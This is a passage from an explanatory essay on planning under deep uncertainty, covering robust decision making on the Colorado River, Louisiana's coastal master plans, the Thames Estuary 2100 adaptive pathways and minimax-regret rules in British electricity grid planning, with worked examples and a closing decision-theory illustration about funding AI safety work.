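The states and other participants then put together four portfolios of measures. Portfolio B favoured reliable deliveries, and Portfolio C favoured the environment. Portfolio A contained every measure in B or C, and Portfolio D contained only the measures in both. Within each portfolio, the analysts ranked the measures by how much water each would yield for its cost.

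Each portfolio was an ordered list of measures rather than a fixed construction schedule. A simulated basin manager checked three signposts every year: the level of Lake Mead, the level of Lake Powell (the large reservoir upstream), and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below their triggers, the manager carried out the next measure on the list. The manager might build very little in a wet future and use up the whole list in a dry one.

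In the Declining Supply futures, Portfolios A and B left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years and cost \$5.5 billion to \$7.5 billion a year. Portfolio C did less well on lake levels but cost \$4.75 billion to \$5.25 billion a year. Portfolio D limited costs and contained the measures that most participants could accept, but it had less capacity to prevent shortages. Portfolio A had the most capacity but included measures that some participants might never accept. The analysts didn't choose a portfolio, which would have required deciding how much a reliable supply was worth.

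The study did identify low-regret measures, meaning ones worth starting in any case. Water Politics lists conservation in cities, industry and farming among them, and the basin later developed some of these measures.

### Revising the triggers

An RDM analysis is meant to be iterative. Evan Bloom, who had worked on RAND's report, did another iteration in a 2015 dissertation. He kept Portfolio A's measures but varied the triggers, comparing five adaptive strategies with two fixed ones (current management and building everything). Earlier triggers reduced the number of futures in which the system missed its goals but widened the range of possible costs. In one simulated future, early triggers kept Lake Mead above 1,000 feet, while the study's original triggers did not.

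Bloom defined a strategy's regret as the extra annual water supply it would have needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. This measures each strategy against a fixed standard rather than against the best available strategy. In his comparison, current management did worst in the dry futures and building everything did worst in the wet ones. Overbuilding can't show up as a shortage, so the comparison must also have counted water that nobody needed. The adaptive strategies performed more evenly, but they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, because a few years of observed flow are a poor guide to the next few decades.

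He also looked at how fast a planner could learn which future was unfolding. If $k$ is a type of future and $D$ is the flow record so far, Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability:

$$P(k \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid k)\,P(k)}{\sum_j P(D \mid j)\,P(j)}$$

In 2012, one of Bloom's planners assigned a 50% probability to Declining Supply, 25% to a worse version, Severely Declining Supply, and 25% to anything else. The river then followed the severe scenario. By 2040 the planner had ruled out "anything else" but still hadn't settled on the severe scenario.

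To illustrate with invented likelihoods, suppose the observed flows have a probability of 0.6 under the severe scenario, 0.3 under ordinary decline and 0.03 under everything else. Weighting these by the prior probabilities gives 0.15, 0.15 and 0.0075, so the updated probabilities are about 49%, 49% and 2%. The planner now knows that the river is drying but has learned nothing useful about which of the two scenarios to build for, and large projects take years to build.

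Bloom turned these results into a schedule of decisions, similar to the adaptive pathways flood planners use. If the basin stayed on a path of below-average flows with severe drought, which resembled conditions at the time, managers would add 2.1 maf a year of new supply or savings by 2030. They would then review the evidence, and if it pointed to the severe scenario, they would need more than 3.6 maf a year in the following decade.

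Bloom calculated that if the probability of the severe scenario was about 30% or higher, the measures in the Basin Study would probably not be enough, and the basin would need larger changes such as water markets, new pricing or new technologies. A ranking by minimax regret alone would not have shown this.

### How much an adaptive plan helped in the Inland Empire

All four Basin Study portfolios were adaptive, so comparing them can't show how much the triggers contributed. An earlier, smaller RAND study allows a better comparison. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RAND's work with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 the agency had adopted a 25-year plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. The plan did not account for climate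 change, and in 2007 RAND helped the agency test it.

The analysts tested the plan in 200 futures, varying six uncertainties. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the futures.

Scenario discovery narrowed the six uncertainties to three: a drop of at least 10% in precipitation, a drop of at least 3% in the share of precipitation that seeps into the aquifers, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water. The plan performed poorly only if all three happened together. If the agency had tested each one separately instead of searching over combinations, it might have concluded that its plan was safe.

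RAND then tested an adaptive version of the plan. The agency would take the same near-term actions, but every five years it would check the projected gap between supply and demand and take corrective action if the gap passed a set limit. This reduced failures from nearly 120 to about 30. The agency also chose to expand recycling and storage of surplus water in the near term, which reduced failures to 25.

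Most of the improvement therefore came from planning to revise. A fixed plan in which the agency made every proposed improvement at once would have done even better, removing almost all of the failures, but Lempert and colleagues ranked it as the hardest to carry out. They ranked the plans by difficulty because they had no better cost data, so the case for accepting 25 failures depends largely on the agency's judgement of what it could manage.

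The improvement also depends on the agency acting as it did in the simulation, where it always noticed the gap at the next five-year review and responded. One agency with its own budget can plausibly do that, and Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped it win support even from customers who were doubtful about climate change. The simulated manager of the Colorado responded just as promptly, but no single manager has the authority to do so on the real river.

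### The shortage and the emergency

While the researchers refined their triggers, Reclamation was operating the reservoirs under 2007 guidelines that had their own trigger. Every August it projects the level of Lake Mead at the start of the next year. If the projection is 1,075 feet or lower, it declares a shortage and cuts deliveries. It first declared a shortage in August 2021. The cuts for 2022, including reductions that the states and Mexico had added in earlier drought agreements, came to about 0.6 maf, most of it from Arizona.

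The signpost and the trigger worked as designed, but the action attached to them was much too small. In June 2022 the head of the Bureau of Reclamation told the US Senate that water users would have to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet in 2023 to protect the reservoirs. She gave the states about two months to agree on a plan, and they missed the deadline. Federal officials also held water back in Lake Powell so Glen Canyon Dam could keep generating electricity. By March 2023 the two reservoirs together held only 27% of what they held in the autumn of 1999.

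A very snowy winter then eased the pressure. In May 2023 the Lower Basin states offered to save 3 maf by the end of 2026, with the federal government paying for most of it. These temporary savings would average less than 1 maf a year, while Bloom's schedule called for lasting savings of 2.1 maf a year by 2030.

The drought was well within the range of futures that the Basin Study simulated. Average flows since 2000 have been below both of the study's limits for the Lower Basin, though the 15 maf limit applies to the average over the whole period to 2060, which wetter decades could still raise. Lake Mead's fall wasn't a surprise either. When the lake reached a low of about 1,040 feet in July 2022, it was still 40 feet above the level that the study used to define failure for the Lower Basin, but there was already an emergency. One reason was Lake Powell's power plant. Another was that officials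 had to act before Lake Mead reached the failure level, since a falling reservoir can't be refilled on demand.

The simulations left out bargaining among the states. The simulated manager put the next measure into effect whenever a trigger was reached. In 2022 the real trigger had already been reached and everyone could see the lake falling, but seven states still couldn't agree on who should use less.

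### New rules for the river after 2026

The 2007 guidelines expire in 2026, and replacing them has given Reclamation a chance to use deep-uncertainty methods for an operating decision as well as in a study. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) traces Reclamation's interest in these methods to the Basin Study, and cites the drought's unexpected length and severity as evidence that the basin needs them. For the new rules, Reclamation provided a web tool that let states, tribes and others design an operating policy and see how it performed in many futures.

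The change in data is at least as important. *A new lens on the Colorado River* (Maven's Notebook, 2025) covers an August 2025 talk in which Laura Lamdin, an engineer at the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, explained the change to a district committee. Planners used to generate futures by the index sequential method, which replays the historical record from different starting years. With a 100-year record and a 40-year plan, the first future uses years 1 to 40, the second uses years 2 to 41, and so on, returning to year 1 after year 100.

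Every historical year then appears in exactly 40 of the 100 futures, so their average flow equals the historical average. No future can contain a year drier than the driest on record. Simulating these futures therefore doesn't test a change in the climate. The datasets for the new rules differ significantly from those used for the 2007 guidelines and the 2019 drought plan, according to Maven's Notebook. The Basin Study had tested a much wider range of flows seven years before the 2019 plan, so planners were slow to apply that range to the rules that governed deliveries.

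Researchers have also worked on generating better operating rules. University of Colorado Boulder's *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin* describes a project that extends many-objective RDM, in which a search algorithm proposes strategies that trade off several goals and analysts then test them in many futures. The team intended the project to help with the renegotiation. It could give the states better options than they would have thought of, but they would still have to choose one.

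### From foresight to action

The clearest example of foresight leading to action on the river is the intake tunnel that the Southern Nevada Water Authority, which supplies Las Vegas, built deep in Lake Mead. *Climate models guide billion dollar water infrastructure* puts the cost at about \$1.5 billion, including the pumping station, and reports that the authority designed the intake using scenarios of future lake levels and climate. Since the intake opened in 2015, Las Vegas has been able to draw water at lake levels that would have left its older intakes dry. The Basin Study did not prompt the project, because construction began in 2008, before the study. The intake protects Las Vegas from a shortage but does not keep water in the lake, and preventing the shortage would require action across the whole basin.

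The authority could act because it was buying protection for its own customers, but stabilising the river requires someone to give up water they are legally entitled to. In comments reproduced in American Rivers' *Report confronts tough choices for the future of the Colorado River* (2021), the water writer John Fleck gave figures for a river no drier than in the first two decades of this century, a scenario he called relatively optimistic. The Upper Basin would have to stay at its current use of about 4 maf a year, and the Lower Basin would have to manage with about 6 maf. With Mexico's 1.5 maf, the total would be about 11.5 maf, 5 maf less than the legal claims.

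The Upper Basin would therefore have to give up growth that the compact allows, and the Lower Basin would have to give up water it already uses. Each benefits if the other gives up more. The Basin Study ranked measures by how much water they would yield for their cost, which helps identify the cheapest way for the basin as a whole to save water but doesn't settle which states should use less. RDM can help people who disagree about the climate agree on a plan, as it did in the Inland Empire, but the Colorado River states could agree on every forecast and still disagree about who should give up water.

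The Basin Study may still have helped. The states might have saved even less without it, though there is no comparable river without such a study to test this against. *Climate models guide billion dollar water infrastructure* reports that the planning exercise presented possible shortages in a way that invited the parties to collaborate. But even with ten years' warning of a specific danger they had helped to identify, the states did not reach a lasting agreement before it arrived.

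In December 2025, with the old rules about to expire, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported on a collection of essays by scientists from around the basin, who found reservoir storage close to depletion and warned that the loss of rain and snow might be permanent. Inside Climate News' *Colorado River Faces ‘Devastating Consequences’ If Another Dry Winter Lands, Experts Warn* reported that the seven states still had no consensus on new rules and that Reclamation was due to publish its decision in the summer of 2026. Anne Castle, a former federal water official, told the outlet there was concern that the decision might not go far enough to stabilise the system, because the federal government has only limited authority to impose cuts without the states' agreement.

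## Flood and coastal plans in Louisiana and the Thames Estuary

After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, Louisiana made one agency, the Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority, responsible for planning for the whole coast and carrying out the projects. Nobody on the Colorado River had the authority to carry out the plans that the analysts simulated. Much of Louisiana's coast is turning into open water because the sea is rising, the land is sinking, and the levees that protect towns from the Mississippi also stop its mud from reaching the marshes.

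### How Louisiana chose its projects

Louisiana's first Coastal Master Plan, in 2007, was largely conceptual, according to *Louisiana Coastal Master Plan*, a guide from the conservation coalition Restore the Mississippi River Delta. The 2012 edition introduced models for choosing projects. Since then the state has divided its proposals evenly between restoring land and protecting against floods, at about \$1 billion a year, or \$50 billion over 50 years, but nobody has set the money aside. A state official told ENR, an engineering trade magazine, that the 2023 plan only outlines \$50 billion in projects. The figure limits how many projects the plan can include.

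RAND built the planning tool that helped the authority draw up the list. Other models first estimated how much land each candidate project would build or keep, and how much flood damage it would prevent, in each environmental scenario. The tool then searched for the set of projects with the largest total benefit that the state could afford. In simplified form, for a scenario $s$, it solved

$$\max_{x}\; \sum_i b_i(s)\,x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le C$$

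Here $b_i(s)$ is the benefit of project $i$, $c_i$ is its cost, $C$ is the budget, and $x_i$ is 1 if the project is on the list and 0 if it isn't. The real tool had further limits, such as the amount of sediment in the river. Planners could run it again with another scenario or budget to see which projects stayed on the list.

The planners measured the benefit of flood protection as the reduction in expected annual damage from storm surge, compared with a future without the plan (Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority, 2023). This measure does use probabilities, so a storm that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and would cause \$10 billion of damage adds \$100 million to the annual figure. Past storms provide some basis for estimating these probabilities, but no comparable record exists for the sea level in 50 years, so the planners used scenarios for that.

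The scenarios changed with each edition, as did the number of projects.

| Edition | Projects | Environmental scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 109 | Moderate, less optimistic |
| 2017 | 124 | Low, medium, high |
| 2023 | 77 | Lower, higher |

In the worse scenario of Louisiana's 2012 coastal plan, the sea rose by about 0.45 metres in 50 years. In the mildest of the 2017 plan's three scenarios, it rose by about 0.43 metres. A project that passed the harsher test in 2012 had therefore passed roughly the equivalent of the easiest 2017 test. Testing a plan in several scenarios gives little protection if all of them are too mild, and the planners took five years to correct the range.

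The Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority's *Louisiana's Comprehensive Master Plan for a Sustainable Coast* (2023) describes robust projects as ones that can provide benefits "under any plausible future condition". This is a weaker standard than the rules for choosing from a payoff table, and the planners still needed a way to choose among projects that met it. Suppose the same money would buy either a low marsh, which keeps 11 square miles above water if the sea rises slowly and 2 if it rises fast, or a higher ridge, which keeps 7 in both cases. Both projects provide benefits in both scenarios, but minimax regret and equal weighting of the scenarios both favour the ridge. Its largest regret is 4 square miles, compared with 5 for the marsh, and its average is 7, compared with 6.5.

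Even in the lower scenario, the 2023 draft claimed that it would reduce storm surge damage by \$11 billion a year and prevent 310 square miles of land loss, according to the law firm Liskow's summary, *2023 Master Plan Brings Updates to Coastal Research and Projects* (2023). Both figures assume that the state funds and carries out the projects.

### The cancelled diversion

The Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion was the plan's best-known project. The state planned to cut a gated channel through the Mississippi's western levee so that fresh water and sediment could flow into the Barataria Basin, as they did before the levees. Crews can also build marsh by pumping in dredged mud, but that marsh starts sinking as soon as they leave. The main argument for the diversion was that it would keep supplying sediment for decades. WWNO (2025), a New Orleans public radio station, reported that supporters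 expected it to build nearly 20 square miles of land over 50 years.

Construction of the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion had begun when Governor Jeff Landry ordered a 90-day pause in April 2025. In a letter quoted in Biz New Orleans' *Louisiana Cancels Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion*, he wrote that the projected cost had passed \$3 billion and could take money from other restoration projects. The US Army Corps of Engineers also suspended the project's permit. The state cancelled the diversion on 17 July. NOAA's *Louisiana Moves to Terminate Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Project* (2025) lists the suspended permit and continuing lawsuits among the reasons.

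Most of the money was to come from the settlement over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The trustees of that money cut the project's budget from \$2.26 billion to \$618.5 million, the amount already paid out, according to St. Mary Now's *State scraps Barataria project, citing cost*. The state can use what remains of the \$618.5 million only to close the project down. When the cancellation was announced, it wasn't clear whether Louisiana would have to pay any of the money back, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2025).

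People involved disagree about what went wrong. Landry said that the cost had doubled since 2016. The conservation coalition Restore the Mississippi River Delta argued in *Louisiana Cancels Landmark Restoration Project, Undermining Decades of Coastal Progress* (2025) that the coastal authority's own actions had led to the loss of both the permit and the project. Oyster growers and others in the fishing industry had opposed the diversion because fresh water would change the basin they worked in. Some critics also doubted the science. After the state cancelled a second diversion, Mid-Breton, in October, LSU Law's *Louisiana cancels Mid-Breton Sediment Diversion Project* (2025) argued that the diversions were unlikely to build land even in the long run, given the river's sediment load and the rising sea. If this is right, the state avoided a mistake by cancelling them, but the models behind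 the plan were wrong.

The plan's scenarios covered the physical environment but not a doubling of costs, a lost permit or a new governor who opposed the largest project. These are difficult to predict, but so is sea-level rise, and RAND had already shown how to include politics in this kind of analysis. In a study of federal terrorism insurance described by Lempert and colleagues, analysts could not predict how much of uninsured property owners' losses a future Congress would cover after an attack, so they tested a range from none to all. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that renewing the insurance programme would cost taxpayers money. They would have reached the opposite conclusion at almost any other level of compensation.

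Louisiana's analysts could have done something similar by adding futures in which the state abandons a project halfway through. A diversion builds no land until its gates open, so in those futures the state spends hundreds of millions of dollars and gets no land. If it stops a programme of dredged marshes halfway, it still has the marshes already built. Adding these futures would have shown how much the plan depended on many years of political support, and the planners could have prepared a smaller alternative before they needed one. The state might still have chosen the large diversion, since finishing it could have been worth the risk. It began considering a medium-sized diversion only as it ended the large one, according to ENR's *Louisiana Pulls Plug on $3B Sediment Diversion Project*.

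### Sequences of defences on the Thames

Louisiana law requires a new edition of the plan every six years, but a review date doesn't commit anyone to a particular change. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, specifies more fully in advance what planners will do as conditions change. It covers London and the estuary, where tidal defences protect 1.4 million people.

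The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, closes when forecasters expect a dangerous storm tide. The riverside walls upstream therefore only have to hold back ordinary high tides, while the higher walls downstream have to hold back storm tides as well. As the sea rises, more ordinary tides will threaten to spill over the upstream walls, and the barrier will have to close more often. But crews need time between closures to maintain the gates. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, put the limit for reliable operation at an average of 50 closures a year. Raising the upstream walls lets the barrier stay open on more tides, so the Agency can stay below that limit for longer.

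The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets out the sequence of works. The downstream defences are to be raised by roughly 30 to 60 centimetres by 2040, and some upstream walls by about 50 centimetres by 2050. London will need an upgraded or new barrier by 2070. The Agency has seven options for this stage, including new barriers at two sites further downstream and an upgrade of the existing barrier combined with marshes that store floodwater. By 2120 it expects to need a barrier with a second set of gates, and locks to let ships through while the gates are shut. Much later, it might have to close the river to the tide permanently.

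The Agency has fixed the height of each upgrade but not its date, so if the sea rises faster than expected, the deadlines move earlier. To keep the options for 2070 open, the Agency also has to secure land for all of them until it chooses one.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat, sets out a general method for this kind of planning. Every action works up to some limit, which they call an adaptation tipping point. For example, a wall of a given height stops giving enough protection at a particular sea level, whatever the year. The date when it reaches that limit depends on the scenario, and might be 2050 if the sea rises fast or 2090 if it rises slowly.

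Planners then draw the actions on a chart that looks like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its limit, with interchanges where another action could take over. A pathway is one route across the map. The planners choose a first action that keeps good pathways available, and decide which signposts to watch and which triggers should make them switch to another action. They can use RDM simulations to set the limits by finding the conditions in which each action fails.

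People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on most of the map, since its limits are in centimetres of sea-level rise rather than years. They have to address the disagreement when they set the triggers, because a new barrier takes decades to plan and build.

### Working backwards to a trigger

If a defence will fail at time $t_{\text{fail}}$ and its replacement takes $L$ years to approve, design and build, the latest safe date for the decision is

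$$t_{\text{decide}} = t_{\text{fail}} - L$$

Planners who watch the sea instead of the calendar need a trigger in centimetres. If the defence fails at a rise of $h_{\text{fail}}$ and the sea rises at a steady rate $r$, the trigger is

$$h_{\text{trigger}} = h_{\text{fail}} - rL$$

Suppose a barrier will fail once the sea has risen 60 centimetres above its present level, and a new one takes 30 years.

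| Rate of rise | Barrier fails | Latest decision | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm a year | Year 75 | Year 45 | 36 cm |
| 12 mm a year | Year 50 | Year 20 | 24 cm |

If planners assume the slower rate and set the trigger at 36 centimetres, but the sea rises at the faster rate, it reaches the trigger in year 30. The new barrier then opens in year 60, ten years after the old one fails. If they set the trigger at 24 centimetres and the sea rises slowly, they also decide in year 30 and open the barrier in year 60, but that is fifteen years before anyone needs it. Each trigger therefore risks a different regret. For a city like London, ten years without adequate protection would probably cost far more than building fifteen years early, so the lower trigger looks better. A shorter lead time would reduce both mistakes, so it makes sense to buy land and finish designs before the sea reaches the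 trigger.

Sea-level rise is also speeding up, so a trigger based on today's rate will come too late. Planners have to use the rate they expect over the whole lead time, which means they still need projections.

### What the ten-year review changed

The Agency reviews its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The first review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected. It judged that a rise much faster than projected was unlikely. According to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021), the second review found that the rise had accelerated in recent decades and that the sea could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100 in the higher climate scenario.

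In 2023 the Environment Agency published new deadlines, and its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* compares them with the old ones.

| Action | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the future barrier | 2050 | 2040 |

The date for the upstream walls moved because the barrier was on course to reach its closure limit earlier. Brand and Haigh's tool simulates the number of closures in many possible futures, taking into account sea level, storm surges, river flow, forecast accuracy and tidal cycles that raise high tides for several years at a time. The barrier has to stay reliable when these cycles peak, and a plan based on the average trend would miss those years. The date changed mainly because of new projections and a better model of closures, as planners in 2016 had little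 reason to act on the tide gauge readings alone.

By contrast, the decision on the barrier moved because the Agency now allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. The new or upgraded barrier must still be working by 2070. The Agency also raised the planning time for the downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Their deadline is still 2040, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. Planners who underestimate lead times can miss a trigger even if they predict sea levels correctly.

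The 2012 plan favoured either upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, but by 2023 the costs and benefits of the options had moved closer together, so the review reopened the choice. If the Agency had committed to either favoured option in 2012, it would have given up alternatives that later looked about as good.

### The barrier may need replacing sooner

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior Environment Agency officials now expect London to need a replacement barrier between 2050 and 2060. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, says construction would reportedly take up to 30 years and cost at least £20 billion. If it takes the full 30 years, the latest safe date for the decision falls between 2020 and 2030 and may already have passed. The published plan still sets the decision for 2040. The Agency's director for flood risk told the Financial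 Times that the Agency was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier, but did not publicly confirm the earlier dates.

The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the entire programme from 2023 to 2100, including the barrier, will cost £16.2 billion, but the barrier alone would now cost more than that.

According to Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, the Financial Times also reported that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035, fifteen years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The Agency can reduce closures by no longer shutting the barrier for smaller river floods, but this increases the flood risk in parts of west London. Raising the walls sooner would require many landowners to cooperate, since parties other than the Agency maintain most of the upstream defences. Rosanes writes that some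 people inside the Agency doubt this is feasible. The Thames plan has a clear signpost and a well-understood limit, but it depends on many owners to act on them, much as the Colorado's managers depended on seven states.

### What counts as success so far

London has avoided a disastrous tidal flood since the Thames Barrier began operating in 1982, thirty years before the plan. The plan's first large upgrades are still to come, so the absence of a flood is very weak evidence of how well the plan works.

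Louisiana has built more. In 2025 it completed 12 projects worth \$363 million and restored or enhanced 9,216 acres of wetlands, according to the Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority. That is about 14 square miles, though an enhanced acre isn't necessarily a new one. The state would probably have built many of these projects without RAND's tool, because it had settlement money that it could spend only on restoring the coast. Judging whether the tool led to better choices than engineers and politicians would have made without it will require seeing how much land survives in several decades, and even then nobody will know how much would have survived under those other choices.

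The strongest evidence for adaptive planning here is the change to London's upstream walls. If the Agency had treated its 2012 schedule as final, it would have raised them by 2065, fifteen years too late by its own later estimate. It found the error 27 years before the new deadline, which leaves time to do the work. The monitoring succeeded, but the Agency hasn't yet had to make an expensive decision because of it. If the officials quoted in August are right about both the barrier's remaining life and the time needed to replace it, the Agency must choose a replacement by 2030 at the latest, and nobody has yet agreed to pay for one.

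## Minimax regret in British electricity grid planning

The operator of Great Britain's electricity system has to make recommendations every year, whereas planners on the Thames can watch the sea for years before they choose a new barrier. The operator recommends how much generating capacity to secure for a future winter and which power lines to start, continue or delay. It has based both recommendations on minimax regret, or least worst regret, using a set of scenarios for energy supply and demand. National Grid originally did this work, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) has taken it over.

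NESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review* gives the operator's reasons for avoiding probabilities. A gas shipper would probably think a low-carbon future less likely than an offshore wind developer would, even if both were honest. If the operator weighted the scenarios, changing one number could change which project it recommended, and outsiders would find it hard to detect abuse. The operator also thought it inappropriate to put probabilities on policies the government hadn't yet decided.

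The operator rejected the rule of minimising the highest cost (maximin, stated in costs) because it would "gold-plate" the network against the most expensive scenario. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared that rule with minimax regret on random tables of costs between 0 and 1, each with three options and two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.343 when minimising the highest cost, 0.329 with minimax regret, and 0.325 when always picking the option with the lowest average cost. Minimax regret therefore lost very little by ignoring the probabilities. The test favours minimax regret, though, because the rule treats all scenarios alike and these scenarios were equally likely.

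### How much capacity to buy for one winter

In its 2015 Electricity Capacity Report, National Grid had to recommend how much capacity Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, reworked the decision with National Grid's data. The report used 19 scenarios, of which five were major and 14 were variations, such as a colder winter or lower demand. The cost of securing $x$ megawatts in scenario $i$ was

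$$f_i(x) = 17{,}000\,E_i(x) + 49{,}000\,x$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the expected shortfall of electricity over the winter, in megawatt-hours. National Grid valued each megawatt-hour of shortfall at £17,000 and priced new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. An extra megawatt therefore pays for itself if the system would otherwise run short for more than about 2.9 hours over the winter.

In each scenario, one level of capacity minimises total cost. Buying less causes shortages that cost more than the money saved, and buying more makes customers pay for power stations they don't need. Regret is zero at that level and rises on either side of it. National Grid considered only 19 levels, each just enough to meet the official reliability standard in one scenario. Zachary allowed any level, and also calculated how much capacity a planner would buy to minimise expected cost.

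| Method | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| National Grid's recommendation | 47.9 |
| Least worst regret, any level allowed | 47.8 |
| Expected cost, five major scenarios equally likely | 47.7 |
| Expected cost, the same without the government's scenario | 48.0 |
| Expected cost, all 19 scenarios equally likely | 48.0 |
| Expected cost, all except the government's scenario | 48.1 |

Zachary considers a difference of 0.1 GW negligible beside the other uncertainties, so the choice of rule hardly mattered in this case. He attributes the small difference to regret curves with similar shapes and to scenarios spaced fairly evenly between their extremes. National Grid had to leave out the government's own scenario to keep its advice independent. Leaving it out did not change the least worst regret figure, but it moved the equally weighted average of the major scenarios by 0.3 GW.

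### The two scenarios that set the figure

Only two of the 19 scenarios determined the 47.8 GW figure, and both were variations rather than major scenarios. One combined slow economic and environmental progress with low demand, and the other combined high consumer spending on energy with a cold winter.

Buying less than 47.8 GW would increase National Grid's regret in the cold scenario, and buying more would increase it in the low-demand scenario. The two regret curves cross at 47.8 GW, and the curves for the other 17 scenarios lie below that crossing. National Grid could have revised any of those 17 without changing the answer, as long as none became more extreme than the cold and low-demand scenarios. Zachary proved that two scenarios are always enough to determine the result when planners choose a single quantity and the cost curves are convex (bend upwards).

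His equations also show which probabilities would lead to the same purchase. Suppose that at any given capacity the expected shortfall in the cold scenario is $r$ times the shortfall in the low-demand one. If only these two scenarios are possible, least worst regret gives the same answer as expected value with a probability for the cold scenario of

$$w = \frac{1}{\ln r} - \frac{1}{r-1}$$

When the two scenarios are nearly the same, $w$ is close to one half. At $r = 10$, $w$ is about 0.32, the figure Zachary found from the data. Many other sets of probabilities across all 19 scenarios would justify the same purchase.

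Anderson and Zachary extended the result to several quantities. If planners choose $n$ quantities and the regrets are regular enough in shape, at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the answer. Planners who avoid debating probabilities therefore have to decide whether a few extreme scenarios belong in the analysis. National Grid examined the sensitivity to these scenarios in its 2017 capacity report, and its recommendation that year held up. In 2021 the government's panel of technical experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

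### Which power lines to build

When a power line is congested, the operator pays some generators to produce less and others to produce more. A new line reduces these payments but costs money to build. National Grid's *Network Options Assessment Report Methodology* (2015) set out the first version of an annual process for comparing the savings with the construction cost. The first report was due by the end of March 2016.

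The operator works out the best set of projects and completion dates for each scenario separately. It calls a project critical if the best plan for at least one scenario has it finished at the earliest possible date. When the best plans differ, the operator calculates the regret in each scenario of every combination of going ahead with or delaying the critical projects, and recommends the combination with the smallest maximum regret.

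The calculation covers only the coming year, on the assumption that planners will soon know which scenario they are in, so the regret of going ahead with a project that turns out to be unnecessary is at most one year's spending. In an invented example, a line is needed as soon as possible in one scenario and never in another, and a year's delay in the first would cost £40 million in congestion payments. Under minimax regret, planners would go ahead in the design stage, when the next year's work costs £2 million, because a regret of £2 million is smaller than one of £40 million. They would delay in the main year of construction, when the work costs £200 million.

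On the same one-year assumption, expected value would favour the design work if the chance of needing the line was above about 5%, but construction only if it was above 83%. A planner who was 90% sure the line would be needed would therefore want to build it, but minimax regret would still favour waiting. NESO acknowledges this pattern in its review, describing the process as proactive early in a project and reticent later.

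In September 2016 the energy regulator Ofgem asked the operator to review the method. Ofgem was worried that a scenario called Gone Green could lead to investments that customers didn't need or didn't need yet. In its review, the operator conceded that the scenarios with the highest and lowest need for new lines decide the result, and that the high one can dominate. Congestion costs can rise without limit, while customers can lose no more than the construction cost of an unnecessary line. The operator still kept Gone Green, because it was the only scenario that met the country's 2050 target for cutting carbon emissions.

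Power lines are built as whole projects, which can make the rule's results stranger. Anderson and Zachary give an example with two identical projects. Building one costs 3 extra in scenario A, and not building it costs 4 extra in scenario B. If planners consider the projects separately, both go ahead, because 3 is less than 4. If they consider them together, the largest regret is 8 for building neither, 6 for building both and 4 for building one, so only one goes ahead. Building just one may be a sensible hedge, but the result then depends on which projects the planners consider together. The method in NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025) allows the operator to divide the country into regions and assess each one in isolation when there are many projects.

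The limit of $n+1$ scenarios doesn't hold for whole projects either. In another of their examples, with three projects and five scenarios, the rule recommends building nothing. Removing any one scenario changes the recommendation, each time to a different set of projects.

### How an option nobody chooses can change the decision

The funder choosing between urgent and patient AI safety work has the same problem. If those are the only two strategies, patient work wins, with a maximum regret of 30 against 35 for urgent work. Suppose someone then proposes a crash programme that puts everything into protections for today's systems. It scores 85 if powerful AI comes early and zero if it comes late.

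| Strategy | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work | 60 | 35 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| Patient work | 30 | 70 | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Crash programme | 85 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

Adding the crash programme, which the funder rejects, makes the funder switch from patient work to urgent work. Patient work would beat either alternative if compared with each alone, but it loses when all three are available.

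Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition that the funder has broken. If a decision maker chooses $a$ from a large menu $B$, and $a$ is also on a smaller menu $A$ taken from $B$, then $a$ should still be the choice from $A$:

$$a \in A \subseteq B \ \text{ and } \ C(B) = a \quad \Rightarrow \quad C(A) = a$$

Here $C$ is the choice from a menu. The funder chooses urgent work from the menu of three and patient work from the menu of two. In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret for this reason. The same year, the mathematician John Milnor published a list of properties that a decision rule ought to have and showed that each of the standard rules lacks at least one. Minimax regret fails because adding an option can reverse its ranking of the existing ones.

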